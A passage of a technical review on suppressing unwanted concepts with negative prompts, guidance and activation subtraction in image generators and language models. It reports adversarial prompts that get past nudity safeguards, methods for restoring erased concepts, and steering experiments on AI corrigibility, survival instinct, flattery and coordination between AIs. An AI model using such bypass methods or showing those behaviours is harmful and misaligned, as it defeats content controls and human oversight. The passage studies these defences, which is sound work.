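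This timetable doesn't apply directly to ordinary language models. They don't gradually refine a sentence from noise, so there is no partly formed cat to cancel. Both runs also take the same finished words as input, so the negative run immediately has the context that shows where a cat might come up.

### A negative prompt that creates its object

In two examples, Ban and colleagues found that a negative prompt could produce the thing it named, an effect they call *reverse activation*. Without a negative prompt, the picture contained no glasses. When "glasses" was the negative prompt for the first three steps only, the finished picture contained glasses. When the negative prompt was used for every step, the picture again contained none.

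Their explanation starts with the first steps, when the image is nearly uniform. Subtracting the features of a tower from a plain background leaves a tower-shaped pattern, much as a photographic negative of a tower still shows a tower. The positive prediction reflects what real images look like as well as the prompt, so it pulls this unnatural pattern towards an actual tower. While the negative prompt is on, its subtraction outweighs the pull. The model's predictions change little from one step to the next, so if the software switches the negative prompt off after a few steps, the pull continues unopposed and the tower forms.

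Ban and colleagues tested both parts of this account. Across five pairs of prompts, the positive prediction pointed more strongly towards the object with the negative prompt on than with it off, as the account requires. Successive predictions had a cosine similarity of up to 99.5% during the first 25 steps. This similarity is weaker evidence, because successive predictions describe the noise in almost the same image and would be similar regardless of what happened to the tower. Ban and colleagues also don't report how often the reversal happens.

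This effect shouldn't carry over to negative guidance on text, because a sentence either contains the word "cat" or doesn't, whereas an image can contain a negative amount of a pattern. Activations are more like images in this respect. When Gaintseva and colleagues subtracted twice the component along a direction, the concept came back with its sign reversed.

### Pink elephants and prompts that name the target

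Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, took ordinary photo captions and added that a pink elephant, a white bear or a gorilla was absent. One prompt described a plate of rice, beans, broccoli and meat and said that a pink elephant was missing, but the elephant appeared prominently in the image. They report that SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion 2, still tended to draw such animals when they used its negative prompt. FLUX, a newer generator that they ran without a negative prompt, also tended to draw them. The paper gives examples of these failures but doesn't count them.

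Objects that a caption rules out can still appear in the image, partly because the text encoders of many image generators barely register negation. In *VSF*, Guo and Du (2025) measured this in CLIP, a widely used encoder. The cosine similarity between "a dog running" and "a dog not running" was 0.92, higher than the 0.87 between "a dog" and "a dog running". A caption that rules out an elephant therefore works much like a request for one, and the negative prompt has to cancel that effect.

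Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Vector Erasure*, explain why that is difficult. If a short positive prompt names the same thing as the negative prompt, the model's two predictions are nearly identical, so their difference is close to zero and multiplying it by γ doesn't help much. They tested this on a version of FLUX with twelve kinds of object, including churches, golf balls and Siamese cats, and used an image classifier to check the pictures for each object.

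| Method | Target still recognised | Other objects recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| Negative prompt | 82.9% | 71.7% |
| Differential vector erasure | 3.3% | 86.3% |

The negative prompt did three times as much damage to the other objects as to its target. This follows from the rule, which subtracts almost nothing when the user's prompt and the negative prompt are both "church". If the user asks for a golf ball instead, the difference between the prompts is large, and subtracting it blurs the picture and distorts its colours.

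Negative prompts worked far better against nudity than against objects. In images generated from 4,703 potentially unsafe prompts, a detector found 605 exposed body parts with no removal method, 163 with a negative prompt and 146 with differential vector erasure. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure on objects to prompts that were short and explicitly named the target.

Their own method compares the target with a fixed "anchor" instead of the user's prompt. The anchor is usually a broader category, such as "cat" for "Siamese cat", so the difference stays large whatever the user asks for. At each step, the method measures how far the prediction for the user's prompt points towards the target and corrects it only beyond a threshold, much like the cap on activations. The classifier's recognition of Siamese cats fell from 100% to zero, though the pictures could still show other cats, since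 the anchor is meant to preserve what the breed shares with them. The extra predictions tripled the time per image, from 5.5 to 16.4 seconds. Correcting only the first 8 of 28 steps cut this to 8.6 seconds, but the detector then found 212 exposed body parts instead of 146.

The cancellation problem should apply fully to language models too, because it comes from the guidance rule, which has no effect on images or text when the two prompts are identical. An anchor could also help with text, but it would require running the model a third time.

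### Two repairs for adversarial prompts

A prompt can cause the same cancellation without naming the target. Attackers search for strings, often near-gibberish, that make a generator draw banned content. In *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*, Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024) showed that the distance between the combined prediction and the negative prompt's prediction is exactly γ times the gap between the two original predictions. As this gap shrinks to zero, the generator follows the negative prompt itself. They found that the gap was below a small threshold 39% of the time with adversarial prompts and 10% with harmless ones.

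Their repair, TraSCE, changes the starting point of the rule to the prediction for an empty prompt:

combined prediction = empty + γ (positive − negative)

If the positive and negative predictions match, the model now draws as though it had no prompt, instead of drawing the unwanted thing. When the two predictions are already close, a second component adjusts the image to bring them closer and trigger this fallback.

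Choi and colleagues address the same attacks with concept removal guidance, their threshold-based alternative to Dynamic Negative Guidance. The method's presence score is high when the prediction for the user's prompt is far from the prediction for an empty prompt but close to the one for the unwanted concept. The score accumulates over the steps so far and includes an estimate of the finished image, so it doesn't depend on the prompt's wording.

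Both papers tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on published sets of adversarial prompts. The table shows the share of these prompts that still produced nudity.

| Prompt set and testers | No defence | Negative prompt | TraSCE | Concept removal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell, Jain and colleagues | 94% | 35% | 2% | – |
| Ring-A-Bell, Choi and colleagues | 93% | 21% | 17% | 1% |
| P4D, Jain and colleagues | 99% | 24% | 4% | – |
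| P4D, Choi and colleagues | 85% | 34% | 29% | 3% |
| MMA-Diffusion, Jain and colleagues | 96% | 44% | 17% | – |
| MMA-Diffusion, Choi and colleagues | 95% | 45% | 49% | 16% |

TraSCE did very well in its inventors' tests, but hardly better than an ordinary negative prompt in tests by Choi and colleagues. The two groups used different negative prompts and detector thresholds. Choi and colleagues set the higher threshold, which should have made every method look better, so the threshold doesn't explain why TraSCE did worse. Each group also had its own method to promote, and the low figures for concept removal guidance come only from its designers.

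When the target is an object, TraSCE also impairs the generator's ability to draw other objects. Across ten kinds of object, it reduced recognition of the target to 0.06%, but recognition of the other nine fell from 78.2% to 55.8%. Choi and colleagues report fewer side effects with their method. On harmless captions, it produced pictures closer to the unedited generator's than a negative prompt did. Their method also worked on newer generators. On the P4D prompts, it reduced nudity from 75% to 6% in SDXL and from 68% to 6% in Stable Diffusion 3, while a negative prompt reduced it to 21% and 14%, respectively.

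They also showed 30 people pictures made after an attempt to remove Van Gogh's style, and asked them to choose the artist from a list of five.

| Method | Van Gogh pictures identified as his | Other artists identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 80.3% |
| Negative prompt | 37.6% | 81.6% |
| TraSCE | 43.4% | 81.5% |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance | 30.4% | 72.4% |
| Concept removal guidance | 25.9% | 82.0% |

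Random guessing among five artists would be right 20% of the time, so the last method came fairly close to making Van Gogh's style unrecognisable. Dynamic Negative Guidance, the correction based on exact conditioning, also did well on this test but weakened the other artists' styles. Concept removal guidance needs three predictions at each step, and the accuracy of its presence score depends on how well the negative prompt describes the concept. Choi and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt to the method may still get past it.

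The empty-prompt rule is easy to define for a language model, but falling back to an empty prompt would be less safe than in an image generator. After "Siamese, Persian and other breeds of", a language model with no prompt will still write "cat", because the preceding words make it likely. A presence score looks more promising because software could compute one by comparing how well different prompts predict the words already written.

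### Subtracting inside the attention layers

Ordinary negative guidance works badly on some newer image generators, which are trained to imitate a slower model in only one to eight steps. In an example from Guo and Du, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo drew a Canadian winter landscape in four steps, with "lake" as the negative prompt. The lake stayed, and the trees behind it came out in garish colours. With so few steps, the predictions for the two prompts have little opportunity to converge on the same object, and the result can look like a blend of both prompts. A language model also has just one step per token, but it can't produce this kind of blend because it draws a single token from the combined probabilities.

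Guo and Du's alternative, *value sign flip*, moves the subtraction into the attention layers. In these layers, each patch of the image collects information from the words of the prompt, and words that match the patch better contribute more. The method adds the words of the negative prompt and reverses the sign of their contributions, but leaves the matching unchanged. If the negative prompt is "umbrella", the subtraction strongly affects a patch that is starting to look like an umbrella and barely affects a patch of empty street. Its strength therefore adapts to each place and step without a separate estimate of whether the object is present.

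To test it, they built NegGenBench, a set of 200 prompts, each paired with a negative prompt that names an essential part of the requested object, such as the wheels of a bicycle. They generated two images for each pair and used Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model to judge the images.

| Method | Unwanted part absent | Requested object present | Image quality (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negative prompt | 19.5% | 99.0% | 0.97 |
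| Ordinary negative prompt, 28 steps | 30.0% | 100% | 0.96 |
| Value sign flip, gentle setting | 42.0% | 98.0% | 0.99 |
| Value sign flip, strong setting | 54.5% | 87.0% | 0.95 |
| Draw first, then edit the part out | 48.8% | 87.5% | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o, told "but with no" wheels | 70.5% | 97.8% | 0.95 |

An ordinary negative prompt removed the unwanted part from only about one in ten of the pictures that would otherwise have included it. The strong setting of value sign flip removed it much more often, but also lost the requested object more often. It added about one second to the fast generator's two seconds per image, while drawing and then editing took 55 seconds. In a small check, the judge agreed with human labels about the unwanted part 85% of the time, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

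GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, got the best results by a wide margin with a plain instruction and no subtraction. But instructions don't always work better than negative prompts. Qwen-Image, an open generator from Alibaba, omitted the part in 10% of pictures when told to and in 19% with a negative prompt. Whether an instruction such as "no wheels" works depends on how well the generator handles negation. These results don't show how language models respond to such instructions.

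Guo and Du also tried naming the main object, a car, in both prompts. This produced a half-cancelled, semi-abstract car, which they suggest as a way to make art. Language models also have attention layers, so someone could try the sign flip on text, but this paper covers only images and video.

### Steering away and forgetting

All these repairs change how prompts steer the picture without changing the model's weights. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* examines methods that edit the weights and finds a similar divide among them. Some interfere with guidance, so that a prompt for the target produces something else, while others make the target unlikely to appear even without a prompt. The two can look alike in an ordinary test, so the researchers tried several ways to make the models generate the target again.

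The table compares one method of each kind on Stable Diffusion 1.4. ESD-x trains part of the model with negative guidance, so that it steers away from the target without needing a negative prompt. Gradient ascent trains the model to be worse at producing images of the target. The figures show how often a classifier recognised the target.

| Test | ESD-x | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt for the target | 3.6% | 0.6% |
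| Input optimised to bring the target back | 65.9% | 0.6% |
| Finishing an image after the original model's first 5 of 50 steps | 37.8% | 1.1% |
| The same after 10 steps | 54.8% | 3.2% |
| Extra noise at each step, best of several images | 30.7% | 2.7% |
| Unrelated objects (higher is better) | 71.3% | 52.2% |

With an ordinary prompt, ESD-x and gradient ascent both seem to have removed the object. But a model edited with ESD-x draws the object again in more than a third of images if another model has done the first tenth of the image generation. After gradient ascent, almost every attempt to bring the object back fails, but the model also becomes much worse at drawing unrelated things.

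The study didn't test negative prompts, but they belong with the methods that interfere with guidance because they leave the model's unprompted predictions unchanged. The test with unfinished images has a close parallel in text. If a user pastes in the opening of a story about a cat and asks a language model to continue it, both runs start from text that already contains the cat.

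## Experiments with negative guidance in language models

Researchers subtracted unwanted predictions from a language model's output before anyone called the technique negative prompting. In 2020 and 2021, three groups used it to make versions of GPT-2 less toxic, meaning less insulting, threatening or obscene. Toxic text became much rarer but did not disappear. Later experiments mostly used guidance to make models follow instructions more closely, so they are weaker evidence about whether it can fully remove a concept.

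### GeDi

In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) steered GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, with a second model about a quarter of its size. They trained the smaller model on online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, so that it could predict the next token under either label. At each step, GeDi uses Bayes' rule to turn the two predictions into the probability that the text so far, plus a candidate token, comes from a non-toxic comment. It then raises this probability to a power ω and multiplies GPT2-XL's probability for the token by the result.

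With ω = 1 and a perfectly accurate small model, this method would condition the output exactly on a concept's absence, one token at a time. But Krause and colleagues trained the small model on comments instead of text generated by GPT2-XL, and they set ω above 1 to strengthen the guidance. They also gave zero probability to some of the tokens most likely to lead to toxic text.

People rated 100 continuations per model from 1 (non-toxic) to 3 (toxic). The prompts were chosen because they might provoke aggressive text without being openly toxic. The average rating fell from 1.45 to 1.17 with one version of the small model and to 1.13 with another, so about a third of the original excess above 1 remained. Ratings of linguistic quality didn't fall.

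### Self-debiasing

Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, came closer to a negative prompt, because their method needs only a description of what to avoid. They ran GPT2-XL twice, once on the ordinary text and once with a line in front announcing that the text contains, for example, rude or disrespectful language. A word that is no more likely after this line keeps its weight. The software multiplies the weight of any other word by

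e^(−λd)

where d is the increase in the word's probability and λ sets the strength.

In the example with "cat", "pet" and "dog", the cat prompt raises only the probability of "cat", from 40% to 80%, so d = 0.4. At λ = 10, the weight of "cat" shrinks to about 2% of its original value, which leaves "cat" at 1.2% and "pet" and "dog" at 49.4% each. Negative guidance at γ = 3 brought "cat" down to a similar 0.8% but also cut "pet" to 9.9%.

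This rule is gentler on harmless words but weak against rare words. If the description raises a word's probability from 0.1% to 1%, d is only 0.009, and at λ = 10 the word loses about 9% of its weight. Negative guidance at γ = 3 would divide the word's weight by 100.

Schick and colleagues considered giving zero probability to every word that the description makes more likely. They decided against it because perplexity, their measure of how well the model predicts ordinary text, becomes infinite if a single word is wrongly excluded. They also set a floor so that no word could lose more than 99% of its weight at any step.

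The method was tested on 1,225 prompts that tend to make language models produce highly toxic text. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, scored the 20-token continuations.

| Method | Toxic | Contains a threat | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 16.2% | 17.5 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 45.7% | 11.3% | 17.6 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 50 | 34.7% | 7.8% | 19.2 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 100 | 29.5% | 6.7% | 21.4 |
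| Ban on 403 words | 44.5% | 15.4% | – |

The strongest setting halved toxicity and made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. The list of banned words hardly reduced threats, probably because threats can consist entirely of everyday words. The wording of the description also affected the results. Replacing the full descriptions with keywords such as "rude" and "violent" left 36.9% of continuations toxic at λ = 100.

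The classifier overestimated toxicity, but human judges saw a similar improvement. On 100 of the prompts, they judged 39.0% of the ordinary continuations toxic and 19.7% of the self-debiased ones. They also rated the self-debiased continuations slightly more fluent, so the rise in perplexity didn't come with visibly worse writing.

One published example begins with a quotation that breaks off just before a death threat. GPT2-XL completed the threat in exactly the same words with and without self-debiasing at λ = 10. The same continuation was probably the most likely in both runs, as "cats" would be after "Siamese, Persian and other breeds of". Schick and colleagues conclude that their method reduces unwanted text but doesn't eliminate it.

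### DExperts

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, replaced the description with two trained models. An "anti-expert" learned from about 160,000 toxic comments, and an "expert" learned from 1.4 million non-toxic ones. At each step, the software adds the difference between their logits to those of GPT-2 Large:

new logits = GPT-2 + α (expert − anti-expert)

They also tried the method with GPT-2 itself in place of the expert. At their setting of α = 2, this is exactly the negative guidance rule at γ = 3, except that the unwanted prediction comes from a specially trained model instead of a negative prompt. This experiment therefore shows what the rule can do when the unwanted prediction is learned from a large collection of examples.

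The experiment used 10,000 non-toxic prompts, with 25 short continuations generated for each. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 was toxic according to Perspective API. Perplexity measures how poorly GPT2-XL predicts the generated text, so lower values suggest more fluent writing.

| Method | Toxic at least once in 25 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 25 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60 |
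| Anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52 |
| Anti-expert and expert | 12.8% | 32 |

The share of individual continuations that were toxic is lower than these figures, because one toxic continuation in 25 is enough to count. But the prompts were harmless and the continuations were at most 20 tokens long, and a longer text would give the model more chances to write something toxic.

Subtracting the anti-expert alone doubled perplexity, even though Liu and colleagues had already excluded the tokens to which GPT-2 assigned the lowest probabilities. A plausible reason is that the anti-expert was trained on online comments, so its predictions differ from GPT-2's in style as well as toxicity, and subtracting them would also remove the style of online comments. The expert was trained on the same kind of comments, so including it would cancel the difference in style.

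GeDi's perplexity of 60 seems to contradict the good quality ratings Krause and colleagues reported, but the two tests used different methods. Krause and colleagues always took the most likely token and had people rate the text, while Liu and colleagues sampled tokens at random and measured perplexity automatically. Well-written text can also have high perplexity if it is unusual for GPT-2.

### When the context favours the target

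Liu and colleagues also used their method to remove negative sentiment, with an anti-expert trained on negative film reviews and an expert trained on positive ones. Some of the prompts were neutral, and others were so gloomy that GPT-2 never continued them positively. The table shows the share of continuations that a sentiment classifier still labeled negative at α = 3.2.

| Method | Neutral prompts | Gloomy prompts |
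|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 100% |
| Anti-expert only | 39.3% | 95.6% |
| Anti-expert and expert | 5.5% | 63.6% |

Subtraction alone barely affected the gloomy prompts. Adding the expert helped far more, but nearly two thirds of the continuations were still negative. This suggests keeping a concept out by pairing the negative prompt with an ordinary prompt that asks for a specific alternative. For example, "Write a guide to choosing a dog or a rabbit" specifies which animals to cover, while "Write a guide to choosing a pet" relies mostly on subtraction to exclude the unwanted one.

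The results of the same experiment also depend heavily on the test prompts. The full method appears to remove the concept almost completely on neutral prompts, but it fails more often than it succeeds on gloomy ones.

### The chatbot study

The sad chatbot comes from a human study by Sanchez and colleagues. They used GPT4All-J, a small open model, and the request for a sad response was one of 25 edited versions of its *system prompt*, the instruction a developer gives a chatbot before the conversation begins.

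They drew 1,740 random combinations of these system prompts with 46 user questions (with repeats, since only 1,150 exist). For each, the chatbot wrote one answer without guidance and another with a guidance scale chosen at random from 1 to 6. Volunteers saw both answers without knowing which was which, then chose the one that better followed the system prompt and the one that better addressed the user's question.

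The 71 volunteers cast 611 votes. Guided answers did best at γ = 3, where they won 75% of the comparisons on following the system prompt. They did about as well as unguided answers on the user's question, winning 52% of the comparisons, and became worse only from γ = 4. If the votes were spread evenly over the six settings, each setting had about 100, so the 75% has a margin of error of roughly eight points.

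The result is good evidence that guidance exaggerates the difference between two prompts, but not that it keeps anything out of the text. The negative prompt was the default instruction to respond appropriately, so it contained no topic or mood that a reader could look for in the answers. A volunteer comparing two answers could also prefer the sadder one even if it was still half cheerful.

Sanchez and colleagues also found that strong guidance can harm other abilities. With CodeGen-350M, a small model for writing programs, the share of programming tasks solved at the first attempt rose from 11.0% to 11.8% at γ = 1.1, but fell to 8.6% at γ = 2. In the cat example, "cat" fell below 1% only at γ = 3. Settings strong enough to suppress a concept may therefore be too strong for tasks that require precision. However, the programming tests subtracted the predictions the model made without the task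 description, not its predictions from a description of something unwanted.

They suggest ranking the whole vocabulary at each step by the difference between the two predictions, as a simple way to see what guidance will do. For the prompt "The dragon flew over Paris, France", compared with no prompt, words about dragons and Paris ranked near the top, while "Queensland" and "1913" ranked near the bottom. Someone using the cat prompt as a negative prompt could check in the same way whether it would suppress "pet" as well as "kitten" and "litter".

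### System prompts with banned words

Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested guidance on more realistic instructions in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*. They took 14 system prompts based on ones written for real chatbots and wrote 239 test conversations by hand. In many, the user asks for something the system prompt rules out. About half add a list of banned words, which makes this the closest of these tests to a removal task.

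The ordinary prompt included the system prompt, and the negative prompt left it out. Guidance therefore exaggerated the effect of the instructions, including the instruction not to use the banned words. The cut-off for implausible tokens brought modest gains.

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share of handwritten tests passed rose from 51.9% without guidance to 57.7% at the best setting, γ = 1.7, but the model still failed more than four in ten. The true gain could be smaller, because the margin of error is about six points either way and Mu and colleagues picked the best of ten guidance settings after seeing the results. Guidance helped more in a separate set of tests designed to distract the model with unrelated tasks, raising the pass rate from 63.3% to 78.8%.

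They repeated the handwritten tests on a version of the model that they had trained to follow system prompts. This version passed 66.5% of the tests without guidance and 68.2% with it. The training had raised the pass rate more than guidance did, and adding guidance to the trained model helped only a little.

The published guidance results don't separate the tests with banned words from the rest, so they don't show how often a banned word still appeared. The chatbot study doesn't report that count either, and the earlier experiments measured toxicity and sentiment, which are broad qualities of a text. None of these experiments measured complete removal of a named concept. Testing this for the pet guide would require generating many full-length guides with the cat prompt as the negative prompt, then counting mentions of cats and indirect references such as "feline" or "litter tray". The test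 would need to be repeated at several values of γ, because a low value may leave cats in and a high one may ruin the guide.

### Training the subtraction into the weights

A model can also learn to make the guided predictions itself, without a second run. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024) presents ELM, a method that trains the weights towards a target that resembles negative guidance. The researchers tested it on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help people build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. After training, the models' scores on these topics were close to the 25% expected from guessing, while their scores on general knowledge stayed high. The trained models also wrote more fluently about the erased topics than models treated with two rival methods.

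These scores are closer to complete removal than any of the toxicity results, but they only measure knowledge. A model that can't answer questions about viruses can still write the word "virus". Even if a model scores low on ordinary questions, the knowledge could still return under other conditions, as the target concept did with ESD-x in image generators.

### Comparison with plain instructions

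Schick and colleagues give two reasons for subtracting a description of toxic text instead of asking for text that isn't toxic. A sentence such as "The following text is not racist" makes a reader expect something connected with racism, because people wouldn't say it before text on an unrelated subject. The models of 2021 also handled negation poorly.

Current models follow instructions far better than earlier ones, but they can still use a word they were told to avoid. The table gives the full results of Rana's one-word test, in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered each question 16 times, for 40,000 answers.

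| Probability of the word without the ban | Answers that used it despite the ban |
|---|---|
| Below 20% | 5% |
| 20–40% | 14% |
| 40–60% | 21% |
| 60–80% | 22% |
| 80% or more | 44% |

To find where suppression failed, Rana applied the model's final conversion into logits to the activations at every layer. This shows which word the model would output if it stopped at that layer. With or without the ban, the forbidden word had almost no probability until the last six of the 28 layers. The next table shows the word's average probability after the final layer, for questions where it was at least 80% likely without the ban.

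| Outcome with the ban | Without the ban | With the ban |
|---|---|---|
| The model obeyed | 93% | 22% |
| The model used the word | 94% | 86% |

When the model used the forbidden word, the feed-forward part of the last layer had raised the word's logit by 12.4, compared with 9.7 when the model obeyed. The attention part had lowered it by 0.8, compared with 1.2 when the model obeyed.

Rana then replaced the activation at the last token, one layer at a time, with the activation from a run without the ban. In the first 18 layers, this made almost no difference. In the last layer, it raised the forbidden word's probability by 38 percentage points in cases where the model had obeyed, so the ban had been suppressing the word through that activation. In cases where the ban had failed, the replacement lowered the probability by up to 15 points. On average, the ban had changed those late activations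 in a way that made the word more likely.

These results come from one fairly small model giving one-word answers. Part of the difference between cases where the model obeys the ban and cases where it fails is also built into the comparison, because the ban can fail only when the word has a high probability.

Other models have similar trouble with negation. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, compared ordinary questions with negated ones, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Eight models gave the same answer to the negated question in 37–71% of the cases where they had answered the ordinary one correctly. The rate was 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, though neither is its maker's strongest model. The six open models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it, which matches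 Rana's result. The questions are odd, and a model might reasonably treat the "not" as a mistake, so a clear request to avoid a word should fail less often.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, also traced failures to the later layers, but to a different part of them. They gave six open models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and compared the logits of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer had the higher logit only 45–58% of the time. Blocking attention to most of the prompt in the later layers raised this to 64–69%, so attention there was promoting the wrong answer. In Rana's experiment, late attention opposed the forbidden word, and the feed-forward part promoted it. The two studies used different models and prompts, so both accounts could be right.

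### Adding guidance to an instruction

Negative guidance could strengthen a ban that the model applies too weakly, by subtracting the predictions it makes without the ban. We can roughly estimate the effect from Rana's averages by treating all other words as a single alternative. At γ = 3, guidance would lower the forbidden word's probability from 22% to about 0.01% in the cases where the model already obeyed, but only from 86% to about 49% in the cases where the ban failed.

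Guidance amplifies the ban's effect, so it would help least where the ban is least effective. Where the ban makes the forbidden word more likely, as it did in 27% of the failures, guidance would increase that likelihood further.

Zhou and colleagues' results are more encouraging. Adding "not" shifted the odds towards the right answer in 95–98% of their prompts, though often not by enough to change the answer. Guidance that uses the negated prompt as the ordinary prompt and the original as the negative prompt would enlarge the shift in all of those cases. It would take an experiment to find out how large γ would have to be to change the answer, and how it would affect the rest of a longer text.

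## Experiments with activation subtraction in language models

Most tests of steering vectors add a concept to a model's text, so there is less evidence about subtracting one. In the subtraction experiments, the target usually became rarer but did not disappear. The reduction ranged from almost nothing to nearly 90%, depending on the behaviour and how the researchers measured it. Stronger subtraction eventually degraded the text.

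### Contrastive activation addition on Llama 2

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced contrastive activation addition in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. The method builds a vector for a behaviour by averaging activation differences over pairs of multiple-choice answers. The researchers built vectors for seven behaviours of Llama 2 Chat, a chatbot from Meta, and rescaled them to a common length. One behaviour was *corrigibility*, the willingness to accept correction. A question for it asked the model to consent to a change that would make it use more slang, with "Yes" showing corrigibility and "No" showing its opposite.

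The researchers added a multiple of one vector to the activation of every token after the user's prompt while the model answered new questions. A multiplier of −1 is constant subtraction. The table shows the average probability, over 50 questions, that the 13-billion-parameter model gave to the answer showing the behaviour. The last two columns show results with a system prompt that told the model to do the opposite.

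| Behaviour | Unedited | Vector subtracted | Opposing system prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 22% | 20% | 22% | 21% |
| Corrigibility | 57% | 45% | 53% | 32% |
| Hallucination (stating invented facts) | 54% | 42% | 47% | 42% |
| Preferring a small reward now | 49% | 44% | 43% | 41% |
| Survival instinct | 35% | 28% | 26% | 28% |
| Flattery | 63% | 56% | 60% | 55% |
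| Refusing requests | 78% | 56% | 74% | 41% |

Subtraction lowered the probabilities of all seven behaviours by 2 to 22 percentage points, and lowered five of them more than the system prompt did. For corrigibility and refusal, combining the two methods lowered the probability by more than the sum of their separate reductions. But every behaviour still had a probability of at least 20%.

These percentages are hard to interpret as amounts of a trait. A model with no leaning would give each answer 50%, while 0% would mean it always chose the opposite. The opposite of corrigibility is resistance to correction, which is also a trait, and probably one that nobody wants to add to a model.

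Open-ended answers are closer to what a user would see. Panickssery and colleagues removed the answer options from 50 test questions for most of the behaviours and had GPT-4 rate how strongly each reply showed the behaviour, on a scale up to 10. The next table gives the average ratings for the 7-billion-parameter model. For comparison, the last column shows the effect of fine-tuning (training the model's weights) on the opposite answers.

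| Behaviour | Unedited | Vector subtracted | Fine-tuned instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Corrigibility | 2.82 | 2.30 | 1.60 |
| Hallucination | 3.28 | 2.60 | 3.96 |
| Preferring a small reward now | 1.65 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| Survival instinct | 4.75 | 4.28 | 0.00 |
| Flattery | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Refusing requests | 4.62 | 4.60 | 4.34 |

Activation subtraction cut the preference for immediate rewards by 88%. It more than halved flattery, although there was little of it to begin with. Corrigibility, hallucination and survival instinct fell by only 10–21%, and refusal hardly changed. The rating for coordinating with other AIs more than doubled, but two strongly cooperative replies out of 50 would be enough to explain the increase.

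Fine-tuning reduced survival instinct to zero, so a behaviour could vanish completely in this test. Unlike subtraction, fine-tuning also made hallucination more common, so neither method was consistently better.

In one published example of subtraction working as intended, a user suggests eating only dessert at every meal. The model calls this "a great idea" when the flattery vector is added, but politely explains that the diet would be unhealthy when the vector is subtracted.

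To measure the effect on general knowledge, the researchers used 570 questions from the MMLU test, with two answer options each. The unedited 13-billion-parameter model gave the right answer an average probability of 63%. Six of the seven vectors, each subtracted separately, lowered this to between 57% and 61%. Panickssery and colleagues describe the effect on MMLU as not significant. But guessing would score 50%, so subtracting the hallucination vector, which caused the largest drop, removed 6 of the model's 13 points above chance.

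Adding the vectors did less harm than subtracting them. For five of the seven behaviours, adding the vector slightly raised the MMLU score, while subtracting it lowered the score by at least as much. These vectors may contain both the behaviour and something that helps a model answer multiple-choice questions. That would be unsurprising, since they were all built from such questions.

To remove more of a behaviour, researchers can subtract the vector with a larger multiplier. Panickssery and colleagues found that larger multipliers made the text worse, according to both GPT-4 and human readers, so they kept the multipliers small.

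### Vectors that work backwards

An average can hide inputs on which subtraction increases the target. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked for such inputs in 40 datasets, most about personality traits and opinions. They used the same kind of vector on Llama 2 7B Chat and Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 14B Chat.

For each question, the researchers multiplied the vector by seven values from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded the logit of the answer showing the trait minus the logit of the other answer. They then fitted a straight line to the results. A positive slope means the vector works as intended. A negative slope means adding the vector makes the trait less likely and subtracting it makes the trait more likely.

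Every dataset had some questions with a negative slope, and in several datasets they made up almost half. Suppose that subtracting a flattery vector lowers the logit difference by 3 on half of the questions and raises it by 1 on the other half. The average falls by 1, which makes the vector seem to work, even though the odds of a flattering answer rise by a factor of e (about 2.7) on half of the questions.

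Part of the cause was the answer format. The researchers had balanced the letters, but the vectors still worked better when one particular letter labeled the answer that showed the trait, and that letter varied by dataset. In datasets that also used "Yes" and "No" as answers, the vectors tended to work better when "Yes" showed the trait. Balancing the pairs doesn't fix this, because the bias lies in how strongly the model responds to the vector.

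In many datasets, the format explained only some of the variation. Some behaviours barely responded to their vectors. Tan and colleagues suggest that the datasets may have been too small or of poor quality, that the model may not represent these behaviours as directions, or that the model may represent what people call one behaviour as several. In the last case, a single vector would average several directions and might fit none of them well.

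Mostly the same behaviours were easy to steer in both models, although the models differ in size, architecture and training data. Switching to another model may therefore not help much with a behaviour that is hard to steer.

Tan and colleagues also tested vectors under prompts that differed from the ones used to build them, some encouraging the behaviour and others discouraging it. The vectors still worked fairly well, but less well on average, particularly in Qwen. They transferred best when the unedited model behaved similarly under the original and new prompts. This is a problem for removing a concept, because a user would most need the vector when the prompt pushes the model towards that concept.

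All these measurements concern one token in a multiple-choice answer. They show that a vector can have the opposite of its intended effect, but not how often it would increase the target in a whole page of text.

### AxBench

Multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, or even 40, are a narrow test. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is much broader, covering 500 concepts for each of two layers in two of Google's open Gemma 2 models. For every concept, another language model writes example responses that contain it, which researchers can use to build a vector. They then apply the vector while the Gemma model responds to ordinary instructions unrelated to the concept.

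A judge model gives each response three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for how well it includes the concept, how relevant it is to the instruction and how fluent it is. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. Gibberish therefore scores zero even if it is full of the concept. Researchers choose the strength of the vector using half of the instructions and report the score on the other half.

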